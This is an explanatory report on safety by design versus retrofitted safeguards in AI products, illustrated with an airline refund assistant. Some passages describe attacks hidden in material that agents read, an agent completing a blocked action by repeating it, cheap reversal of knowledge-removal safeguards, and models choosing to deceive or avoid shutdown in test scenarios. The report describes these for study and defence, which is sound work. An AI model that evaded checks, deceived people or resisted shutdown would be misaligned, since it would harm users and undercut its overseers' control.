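# Safety by design and retrofitted safeguards in AI products built under commercial pressure

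## What safety by design and retrofitting mean for an AI product

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Most people use these models through products that companies have built on them, such as a customer-service assistant on an airline's website. These products can do harm in ordinary ways. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, the airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

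Safety by design means looking for such dangers during design and development and reducing them before people use the product. Retrofitting means adding a safeguard, or changing the model, once people are using it. A safeguard is any measure that makes a harmful or wrong output less likely or less damaging. The choice is hardest for companies under commercial pressure, because early safety work can delay a release, while late work leaves the first users to find the faults.

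### The layers of a product

Pan, Hong and Xie stress that a deployed system includes data, software, tools, memory and the people who oversee it, as well as the model. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair goes wrong although no single part seems to have failed. A team can intervene at several points to prevent this. The table lists them for an airline that builds an assistant on a rented model. The times are rough estimates for making each change, excluding testing.

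| Layer | What it does | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The long first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text | The supplier | Months |
| Post-training | The later stage, which shapes the model's behaviour, such as what it refuses | The supplier; the airline only if it can fine-tune the model (train it further on its own examples) | Days to weeks |
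| System prompt | Standing instructions that the product sends with every query | The airline | Minutes |
| Retrieval | Fetches documents, such as fare rules, for the model to answer from | The airline | Minutes to replace a page, weeks to rebuild the search |
| Tools | Let the model act, for example by issuing a refund | The airline | Minutes to withdraw one, weeks to build one |
| Input and output filters | Block or alter dangerous queries and answers | The airline, or the platform that hosts the model | Minutes to tighten a threshold, weeks to train a new filter |
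| Interface | Shows answers, sources and warnings, and offers a way to reach a person | The airline | Days |
| Monitoring | Records live answers and alerts staff to trouble | The airline, and the supplier for its own service | Days |

Most product teams are in the airline's position. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents, products in which a model carries out a task in several steps, often with tools. Seventeen of the teams used closed models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay with the supplier. Fourteen did not tune any weights. Teams said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that they may have to repeat it when a new version of the model comes out.

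Their effort goes into the prompt instead. In the survey that accompanied the interviews, people wrote the prompts for 79% of the deployed systems by hand, sometimes with a model's help. About half of the prompts were shorter than 500 tokens (word fragments), but a few were longer than 10,000. The interviews suggest that these long prompts are mostly for products used by outside clients, which need extensive safeguards.

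Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps* makes much the same division. Microsoft treats the model and the safety system around it as parts of the platform, common to many applications, and the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the interface as dependent on what the application is for. A team that rents its model can still influence the first two layers, though only by choosing the model, and Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, a training page for developers, lists that choice as a safeguard.

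Even in the layers that are quick to edit, a five-minute change can require a day of testing. Pan, Hong and Xie want teams to document every change to a prompt, policy, model or tool and to retest whatever the change affects, because evidence about the old configuration may not hold for the new one.

### Where the idea comes from

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (2019), began work on safety by design in 2018. It wanted companies to consider users' safety during development instead of adding safeguards after users had come to harm. Its *Safety by Design* page asks companies to anticipate, detect and eliminate harms before they occur, and to replace "moving fast and breaking things" with "moving thoughtfully". The Commissioner had online platforms in mind, and many of the recommended steps, such as moderation procedures and tools for blocking other users, suit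 a social network better than an assistant.

Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, applied safety by design to generative AI. Its *Generative AI* (2023) keeps the contrast with retrofitting but extends the work across a model's whole life, in stages it calls develop, deploy and maintain. During development, a company removes abuse material from the training data. At deployment it scans both prompts and outputs, and during maintenance it withdraws older models as safer ones replace them. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a longer paper that Thorn wrote with the organisation All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, also describes a less obvious risk in development. An image model can combine things it has learned separately, so a training set with both pictures of children and adult sexual content is risky even if it contains no abuse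 material.

On Thorn's account, safety by design continues after launch, so it can be hard to distinguish from retrofitting. The difference is when the company devised the measure. If the airline builds a button for reporting bad answers before launch, the button is safety by design, even though customers press it for years afterwards. A new filter that the airline adds because of those reports is a retrofit.

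### Remove the danger, guard against it, warn

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, ranks five kinds of safeguard from most to least effective. Designers should first choose a design without the hazard. If they cannot, they should change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe. The remaining safeguards are, in order, engineered features that interrupt an accident as it unfolds, devices that warn people, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

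Suppose the airline fears that its assistant will pay refunds to people who aren't entitled to them. Removing the assistant's refund tool eliminates the hazard. A cap on each refund limits the loss. An automatic check against the booking record stops a wrong payment before it is sent, and staff get an alert when refunds jump. Written instructions to staff rank lowest, along with the notice under the chat box that the assistant can make mistakes.

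The Department of Defense never classes a hazard as "eliminated" on the basis of warnings or training, which rank lowest among safety measures. For hazards in its two most serious classes, which include any permanent disability and any loss of $1 million or more, it says designers should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone. The seat belt, the eSafety Commissioner's favourite comparison, ranks only in the middle because it protects the passenger without making a crash less likely.

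The EU's AI Act contains a softer version of the same sequence for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 9(5), as it stood on 27 July 2026 according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, they must add controls for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give information, and sometimes training, to the organisations that use the system.

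The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to follow a nearly identical list "in the order given". Article 9(5) lacks those words and only implies an order, by referring to risks that "cannot be eliminated", which suggests that the provider must first try to eliminate them. A software company therefore probably has more freedom to add a filter instead of eliminating a risk than a lathe manufacturer has to add a guard.

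Article 9 also requires providers to test the system before putting it on the market, against measures and thresholds set in advance. Such a threshold is a launch condition, meaning a result set before testing that the product must reach before release. Providers must also keep managing risk throughout the system's life, using what they learn from monitoring it on the market, so the law does not treat later safety work as a failure.

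### When a safeguard arrives and where it sits

The contrast between design and retrofit tempts people to picture safety by design as something inside the model and a retrofit as a filter bolted on outside. But the date of a safeguard and its place are separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

- **Before launch, inside the model.** A developer matches its training data against a database of known abuse images and removes what it finds, as Thorn recommends.
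- **Before launch, around the model.** One team in the study by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues gave its agent read-only access, so that the agent could write bug reports for engineers but could not alter the live system.
- **After launch, inside the model.** A supplier learns that its model gives dangerous medical advice and retrains it.
- **After launch, around the model.** The airline finds that its assistant invents discounts and adds a filter that holds back any answer with a price in it.

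Pan, Hong and Xie rightly treat both retraining the model and tightening a gate as repairs. A filter that a team plans and tests before launch is safety by design, even if it looks external to the model. Under the heading "Design for safety", Google's guidance for developers likewise describes a well-trained model surrounded by safeguards that reject unacceptable inputs and outputs. If safety by design meant work on the model's weights, most of the teams in the interview study could not practise it. *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots*, an article for the World Economic Forum, makes the related complaint that debate about general-purpose models crowds out the safety of the products that people actually use.

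In the engineers' ranking, a safeguard outside the model can also come above one inside it. Post-training a model to refuse certain requests reduces a risk by making harm rarer, while taking away the refund tool, a change outside the model, removes the hazard.

Whether a change counts as a retrofit also depends on whose product is meant. A supplier that retrains a model already on sale is retrofitting it. For an airline still building its assistant on that model, the same improvement arrives before launch. An airline whose assistant is already live gets a change to its product that it did not design and may not have tested.

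### Hallucination, groundedness, accuracy and repeatability

To judge whether a safeguard works, a team has to know which fault the safeguard is meant to reduce. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement the model presents as fact. Groundedness is the degree to which the supplied documents support an answer, whether or not those documents are right. Accuracy is the share of queries the product answers correctly. Repeatability, which some papers call consistency, is the degree to which the same query gets the same answer or outcome each time.

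Suppose the airline's current rule gives customers 30 days to claim a refund, but a forgotten page in its document store still lists 90. A tester asks the assistant the same question ten times.

| What happens in ten runs | Accuracy | Groundedness | Repeatability | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" every time, from the current page | 100% | Full | Full | None |
| "90 days" every time, from the old page | 0% | Full | Full | Yes: false |
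| "30 days" every time, with no page on refunds | 100% | None | Full | Yes: unsupported |
| "30 days" seven times, "60 days" three times, from the current page | 70% | 70% | Low | In three runs |
| Hands the query to a person every time | 0% | Does not apply | Full | None |

An automatic check that compares answers with the supplied page would pass "90 days". The remedy is to delete the old page, and retraining the model would not help. Handing a query to a person is a form of abstention. It adds nothing to an accuracy score, but Pan, Hong and Xie count it as reliable behaviour when the system has detected that its grounds for an answer are incomplete.

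In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how consistently a product succeeds or fails at the same task. They run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, *p*. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the product's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Because the formula counts only success and failure, an assistant that answers "60 days" on Monday and "45 days" on Tuesday still scores 1 if both answers are graded the same way.

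Two products with the same accuracy can differ widely in repeatability. Suppose one assistant always answers the same 70 of 100 queries correctly and always gets the other 30 wrong, while another has a 70% chance of success on every query. Both are 70% accurate, but the first scores 1 for repeatability and the second scores 0.16. The first is a much better starting point for building safety in, because testers can find the 30 bad queries before launch and route them to a person. The second may answer a query correctly in testing and then get the same query wrong for a customer.

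### The commercial constraints

Deadlines, rivals' releases, cost per query, response time and dependence on a supplier's model often limit how much safety work companies do before launch.

A deadline fixes the time for testing before anyone knows how many faults the tests will find. If a rival releases its product first, customers may settle on it while the company waits. Each safeguard that calls a model adds to the cost of a query. If the airline has a second model check every answer, it pays for that check on every query for as long as the product runs. A filter that needs the complete answer also slows the response, because the customer can't start reading until the whole answer has been generated and checked.

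Cost and speed constrain some products much more than others. In the survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 66% of deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. The interviewed teams that used the most powerful models said the running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose work the agent supports. These figures date from 2025 and cover systems that had reached at least a pilot, and 52% of the systems mainly served a company's own employees. But five of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time, including makers of voice agents that must keep up with a conversation. One team with a very large volume of work had tuned an open model on its own hardware because rented models would have cost too much. An airline's public chatbot is more like these cases than like a tool that processes insurance forms overnight.

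Relying on a supplier's model can undo safety work a team has already finished. Teams develop prompts and tests around one particular model, and a newer model can break them. One interviewed team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. Upgrading also may not make the product much more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of releases, well behind the gains in accuracy. The interests of supplier and customer can conflict even when both care about safety. Thorn advises suppliers to withdraw old models once safer ones exist, but each withdrawal creates a deadline for products built on the old model to pass their tests again.

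## Listing what can go wrong and designing it out

A team has to identify a danger before it can design it out, and many product teams have not agreed on what counts as a fault. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who build products on language models. One said the hardest thing had been answering "What is a bug?", a question that had started many arguments.

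Safety engineers try to have that argument before building starts. They settle what the product is for and who will use it, then list the losses they want to avoid. They work back from each loss to the hazards that could cause it, then write a requirement for each hazard and a test for each requirement.

Suppose the airline in the earlier examples is building its assistant to handle refunds. Passengers write to it in a chat window. It explains the refund rules, looks up the booking, decides whether the claim is valid and, if so, refunds the card used to buy the ticket. Passengers can claim within 30 days of a flight that the airline cancelled or delayed by more than three hours, and a member of staff must approve any refund above $500. The intended users are passengers with a booking and the staff who take over unusual claims. The assistant is not meant for visa advice or homework help, though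 some people will ask for them.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields often use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps.

The first step is to define the losses and hazards. A loss can involve anything a stakeholder values, such as a life, money or private information. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Reversing the hazard gives the requirement, so "aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart". Leveson and Thomas warn against naming a faulty part at this stage. "The model hallucinates" is a cause, while the hazard is that a passenger acts on a refund rule the airline does not have. An outdated web page can produce the same hazard, and a team that listed only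 "hallucination" might never check the page.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The refund assistant sends orders to the payment system and receives booking records, while staff can approve or stop a payment. Drawing this may be enough to expose a gap, such as nobody telling the people who write the refund policy what the assistant is saying about it.

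In the third step, the team asks how each order could be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives four possibilities, each with a template for a requirement. For the order "pay this refund", the assistant might fail to pay a valid claim, or pay an invalid one. It might pay at the wrong time, such as before checking who is asking. The fourth possibility, stopping too soon or continuing too long, hardly applies to a single payment, although an assistant that retries after a slow response and pays twice comes close. For the invalid payment, the template produces the requirement "the assistant shall not pay when the claim is more than 30 days old", which a tester can check.

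The fourth step is to find reasons the unsafe order might occur, such as a booking system outage or a passenger claiming to have a manager's permission. The test cases come from these reasons.

Several groups have recently tried the method on AI products. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied it to an assistant that resolves calendar clashes. They listed the people it affects and what each of them values, then counted the violation of each value as a loss. For example, the user values privacy, and the assistant might email colleagues that a meeting has to move because of an appointment at a sexual health clinic. The team therefore required notification emails to leave out private information, and restated this as a rule that software can enforce, which stops anything marked private to the user from passing into the email tool. In a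 formal model of the system, a program that searches possible sequences of actions quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The team has not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a working product.

STPA also finds hazards that have little to do with the model's answers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied the method to an AI tool for safety analysis and found, among other things, unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with known errors.

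### Three hazards for the refund assistant

| Hazard | Loss | Requirement | A first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger acts on a refund rule that the airline does not have | The passenger's money, or the airline's if it has to honour the rule | Every rule the assistant states must match the current policy | Ask about each rule, and about some that do not exist |
| Two passengers with identical claims get different outcomes | Fair treatment | The same facts must lead to the same decision and the same sum | Submit one claim 20 times in different words |
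| The assistant pays a refund that neither the rules nor the staff allow | The airline's money | No payment may leave without authority | Submit a late claim and say that a manager has approved it |

A test that checks only the final state of the database can miss an invented rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a simulated conversation in which an airline agent offered to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent also promised a $100 certificate because the passenger was a Silver member, although Silver members were not entitled to one, and made up a restriction on buying travel insurance. The conversation ended before the agent changed anything in the database, so the database was correct and the benchmark gave full marks. To catch this hazard, testers have to read what the agent told the passenger.

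Unequal treatment can come from the airline's own policy as well as from the model's variability. *PolicyBank* (2026) examines the written rules of a test airline that researchers often use. Those rules offer compensation for a delay only to passengers who want to change or cancel their booking, so someone on the same flight who keeps the booking gets nothing. *PolicyBank* treats this as an error in the policy, and an assistant that applied the policy perfectly would repeat the error every time. Before testing for equal treatment, the airline has to decide which facts make two claims identical.

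A team could borrow Rabanser and colleagues' checks for unauthorised payouts. The checks flag an agent that refunds more than the customer paid, opens an account based on a name alone, or bends a rule because of an emotional appeal, a false claim of authority or a threat to complain. An agent that refuses a forbidden request passes, no matter how much the customer wanted it.

### The Air Canada ruling

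Air Canada's chatbot invented a rule in November 2022. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. In February 2023, after a long exchange of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

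In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The link to the correct page did not help the airline, which could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

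A hazard analysis would very probably have listed wrong answers about refunds, since refund conditions are an obvious subject for an airline's chatbot. That hazard leads directly to a requirement that the chatbot's answers match the policy page. The team could have tested this by asking the chatbot whether a customer can apply after flying. That question is easier to think of in hindsight, because a hazard analysis only names the hazard, and the team would still have had to go through the policy rule by rule. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, so the case may not involve a language model, but the hazard is the same with or without one.

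### Narrower scope and fewer permissions

Taking away the assistant's refund tool rules out unauthorised payments, but the assistant can then only explain the rules and pass every claim to staff. Passengers have to wait for a staff member, and the airline has to pay for that person's time.

Many teams accept this tradeoff. For *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, Parnin, Soares and colleagues interviewed 26 engineers who were adding assistants to software products. They found that many of the assistants could carry out only a few commands. One engineer thought it was dangerous to let the assistant act without the user's intervention.

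In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small models on a benchmark of attacks, some typed directly to the agent and others hidden in material it reads. When software let the agents read records but change nothing, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. It did not fall in the telecom part of the benchmark, where the ordinary tasks required no changes. A team can therefore estimate the loss in advance by counting how many of the product's tasks need permission to make changes.

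Permissions can also be more specific than read or write. Doshi and colleagues sort actions into those that software blocks, requires, allows freely, or sends to the user for confirmation. The airline could block payments to any card except the original one, require a booking lookup before each payment, and allow small refunds without further checks.

### Retrieval, citations and fixed answers

Giving the model the current refund page and making it cite the passage it used makes it less likely to invent a rule. The airline has to keep its pages up to date, and each search slows the answer a little. Citations are a weak protection if the passenger has to check them. The chatbot Moffatt used linked to the right page, but he still relied on its wrong answer. Citations are more useful when software compares the answer with the cited passage before the passenger sees the answer.

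Because the airline has few refund rules, it could go further and have the model choose from a set of approved answers. The product would then print the chosen answer word for word. This prevents the model from inventing wording and makes answers more repeatable. But the model can still choose the wrong answer, and a passenger with an unusual problem will get a reply that does not quite fit.

Fixed formats are also useful between the model and other software. The assistant might have to return a booking number, a claim type and a date, and nothing else. Parnin and colleagues found that this took a lot of work. Models added fields that were not in the format, and one team saw fewer errors after it accepted the layout the model tended to produce. Suppliers now offer settings that force a model's output into a given structure, which guarantees that the date field contains a date but not that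 the date is correct.

### Ordinary code for sums and eligibility

Code can often decide whether a refund is due and how much it should be. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test in which agents serve simulated customers, gives its airline agent a compensation policy in plain English. For a booking with *n* passengers, it amounts to this:

- $100 × *n* if the airline cancelled the flight
- $50 × *n* if the flight was late and the passenger changes or cancels the booking
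- nothing in any other case, or if the passenger has no silver or gold membership, no travel insurance and no business-class ticket

A few lines of code will compute this the same way every time from the airline's records, so the model only has to interpret the message and find the booking. This removes most of the risk of unequal treatment and unauthorised payouts, as long as the written rule is right.

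Recent experiments mostly test a looser arrangement, in which the model proposes an action and code checks it against the rules before it goes through. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a model translate the written policy into such rules. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, compared their own system with an existing code check called ToolGuard. Both papers used the airline tasks in *τ²-Bench*, while Sankar and colleagues combined these with the benchmark's shop and telecom tasks.

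| Experiment | Agent's model | Forbidden actions, without and with the check | Useful work, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% and 2.6% of the changes it made | 39.2% and 47.6% of tasks completed |
| Sankar and colleagues | Five Qwen models | At least 33 and 0 actions | 72.7% and 70.9% of tasks completed |
| Kang and colleagues | GPT 5.4 | 86.5% and 96.9% of forbidden requests handled correctly | 43.3% and 21.2% of permitted changes completed |

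All three checks reduced rule-breaking. Sankar and colleagues' count of zero violations overstates how well their check worked, because they counted violations using the same rules that blocked the actions, and those rules covered only the part of the policy that had been put into code. When a model judge compared the conversations with the full written policy, it found a breach in 6.5% of them with the check and 9.7% without.

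The experiments found different effects on useful work. ToolGuard halved the number of permitted changes that GPT 5.4 completed. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the agent completed more tasks, although it made only a third as many changes. This may be partly because their smaller model broke a rule in two-thirds of its changes, so most refusals stopped a mistake and gave the model another chance. They also measured pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs of the same task succeed. Pass^5 rose from 20% to 32%, but with 50 tasks the difference could be due to chance. The gains for two, three and four runs were statistically significant.

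The quality of the rules also matters. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a check for the same airline that would have blocked none of 49 correct actions. The rules in *NOMOS* wrongly refused passengers with the cheapest tickets who wanted a better cabin on the same flight. The researchers' hand-written scoring rules contained the same misreading, so the score could not reveal it. An airline that writes its tests from its code without checking the policy could make the same mistake.

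Automatic translation of a policy into rules needs checking too. When Yu and colleagues switched off their checks on the rules, 8 of the 14 airline rules could not work. One shop rule blocked every action until the customer had logged in, including the lookups needed to log in.

Kang and colleagues' own system is designed to keep the agent useful. Before each reply, a second model identifies which step of the procedure the conversation has reached and instructs the agent on what to do next. On the airline tasks, this raised pass^4 from 46% to 62%, and the agent completed more of the permitted changes. The system costs about $0.40 per conversation, while the check in *NOMOS* takes microseconds and calls no model. Kang's system is also easier to get around, because an agent can ignore the instruction and complete a blocked action by immediately repeating it. In a refund assistant, code should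 make the final decision on payments, even if a model guides the rest of the conversation.

### Handing the claim to a person

When no rule covers a claim, or a fact is missing, the assistant can abstain and pass the claim to staff. This prevents a guess, but it takes staff time and adds a wait. Teams have to watch for both early and missed handovers. In 18 failed conversations that Kang and colleagues examined, their system handed the customer over too early in 10, and the agent omitted a necessary handover in the other 8.

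Human approval lets the assistant keep working but holds back the final action, and it matters who approves. In the airline test by Yu and colleagues, 61% of the 226 blocked actions were changes the customer had not confirmed. Asking the customer prevents cancellations they don't want, but it doesn't prevent unauthorised refunds, because the customer will gladly approve them. Airline staff need to approve refunds.

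If the airline receives 1,000 claims a day and each approval takes three minutes, approving them all would take 50 hours of staff time. If 50 of those claims exceed the $500 limit, approving only those would take 2.5 hours. Safety is another reason to ask less often. Doshi and colleagues point out that people who get too many confirmation requests stop paying attention to them.

### Can anyone list the hazards of a general-purpose model?

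A language model will respond to almost anything a person types, so listing what could go wrong may seem pointless. The list can be enormous even for a modest product. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to help analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They found 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and acknowledge that such an analysis quickly becomes unmanageable.

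The list is that long largely because it is so detailed. Hong and colleagues merged their hazards into 50, and Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten at the top level. A broad hazard such as "A passenger acts on a refund rule that the airline does not have" covers every false refund rule the model could invent, in any wording. The long list was also cheap to produce, at less than $2 for the model's part in analysing the losses, and it included hazards that the researchers say they would otherwise have missed, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. They argue that "unintended consequences" are often ones that nobody tried to anticipate.

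Doshi and colleagues accept part of the objection. They think general-purpose agents are hard to secure because nobody can state precise requirements for so many uses, and they recommend building agents for narrow tasks. Structured analysis may still help with broader systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published scenario about controlling an advanced model and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. But he used only one scenario, and he proposes STPA to supplement other safety work.

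Narrowing an assistant's use makes it easier to list the hazards from its actions. If an airline's assistant can only look up bookings and pay refunds, there are only two abilities to analyse, whatever passengers type. Narrowing helps less with what the assistant says, because the underlying model can still discuss anything, and may do so even when instructed to stick to refunds. For example, a stranded passenger may ask it whether to skip a dose of medicine. The airline can add a filter for questions outside the assistant's scope, but it should expect to discover some hazards only in testing, in a staged release or in live use.

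The product also needs monitoring, which can have hazards of its own. Hong and colleagues planned a dashboard for their trail assistant, then noticed that nothing in the plan required anyone to look at it. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms, and a named person to check each month that the operator was still watching.

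## Placing safeguards inside the model or around it

An airline's refund assistant can answer a stranded passenger's questions about medicine because the underlying model learned about medicine before the airline rented it. There are four main points at which to make a harmful answer less likely. The model's supplier can filter or rewrite the data before pretraining, shape the model's behaviour in post-training, or try to remove particular knowledge afterwards (unlearning). Once the product is running, the supplier or the airline can screen queries and answers with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories.

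*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that changing the model itself takes large datasets, a lot of computing and access to the training process. Adding prompts or filters doesn't require any of these.

### How the four methods work

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data so that a model would learn little of the biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first searched every document for terms on a blocklist. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to matter and went straight into the training set. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, could then check whether the rest dealt with the dangerous material. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second check and dropped everything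 the blocklist caught, about 8% of the documents.

Rewriting harmful training text keeps the subject but changes how it is presented to the model. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite the harmful ones. A page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then into short educational texts about the ethics involved.

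In post-training, the developer takes a model already trained on data from the web and trains it further on good answers, including refusals, or rewards the answers that raters prefer. This is much cheaper to repeat than pretraining, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes evidence that it often works as a "wrapper", which suppresses the model's capabilities without removing them.

Unlearning aims at the knowledge itself. In one common method, the developer trains the model until its internal activity on the unwanted subject is close to random, while holding its activity on other subjects steady. Circuit breaking, a related method, scrambles the model's processing of harmful material. The results tend not to last. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, cite several studies in which a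 few hundred steps of further training brought the knowledge back. (A step is one adjustment of the model's weights.)

Run-time classifiers add a safeguard without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with weapons. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of what is permitted, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate thousands of example queries and answers of both kinds, then trained two classifiers on them. One classifier checks the query, and the other scores the answer as the model generates it and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold, so the user can start reading at once.

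### Removing knowledge before training

O'Brien and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. On questions about that subject, filtering worked about as well as circuit breaking, and the filtered models did no worse on other subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

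Circuit breaking lost its effect even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models showed no more of the excluded knowledge than before. This result matters more to most product teams than resistance to deliberate tampering. For example, an airline that fine-tunes a model on old customer emails could accidentally weaken the supplier's safeguards.

Filtering has a serious gap in products that use retrieval. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood everything the researchers tried. The gap can also be useful, because a supplier could train a model without certain knowledge and give only trusted customers a searchable library that contains it.

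The durability is also modest in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the data to be harder, since the research dataset they used, including its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. In an experiment with models of proteins, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data. This reduced performance on viruses more in larger models, but about $80 of computing was enough to restore it in a model with 3 billion weights. These sums matter for models whose weights anyone can download, whereas an airline's passengers can't retrain a model that stays on the supplier's servers.

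Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model won't learn precise scientific knowledge if the small share of documents containing it is removed, but that it needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a bad request. Filtering is similarly limited for image models. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model trained without any images the filter had classed as unsafe still gave unsafe outputs 16.6% of the time. Fine-tuning it only on safe images raised that rate to 25.3%.

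### Teaching a model to handle harmful requests

To test how this affects behaviour, Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data, gave them all the same kind of safety post-training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, as a customer might. The table shows how often the finished models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
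|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with harm tags and safety-aware decoding | 8.4% |

A model trained only on safe pages did slightly worse than one trained on unfiltered pages. Maini and colleagues think it never learned to recognise harmful material, and so never learned how to respond to it.

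For the method in the last row, the researchers scattered a special tag through harmful passages during pretraining, so the model learned to predict the tag wherever text was turning harmful. Ordinary decoding generates text by repeatedly picking one of the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability. Safety-aware decoding keeps several possible continuations going and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. This takes more computing and requires access to the model's probabilities, so the supplier usually has to run it.

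With tags added only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% with tags in pretraining. All the main versions had looked safe before the mathematics training, but it nearly quadrupled the standard model's failure rate, while the safety-pretrained models' rates hardly rose. A team that tests a model only before fine-tuning it could miss such an increase.

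### Starting early or late

If training data can make a model safer, suppliers need to know when to introduce it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested different starting points for the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained four 1.7-billion-weight models on 600 billion tokens each. One received the interventions from the start, one after 20% of training and one after 60%. The later two trained only on safe text until then, and the fourth model did so throughout.

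Under ordinary decoding, introducing safeguards 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining usually produced the safest model. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe immediately after pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. Under safety-aware decoding, starting at the very beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. But against attacks tailored to each model, safety-aware decoding held up better when the safeguards started at 20% or 60%.

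Introducing safety data early did not make the models less capable. Models that had it from the outset averaged 37.2% on seven ability tests, while the others averaged between 35.6% and 36.7%. But an earlier start also meant more safety data, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that more data did not consistently make the models safer.

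Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed what a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned about AI. About 1% of its training data was generated articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. They tested the model on scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without the extra documents. Its scores on seven ability tests were 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average.

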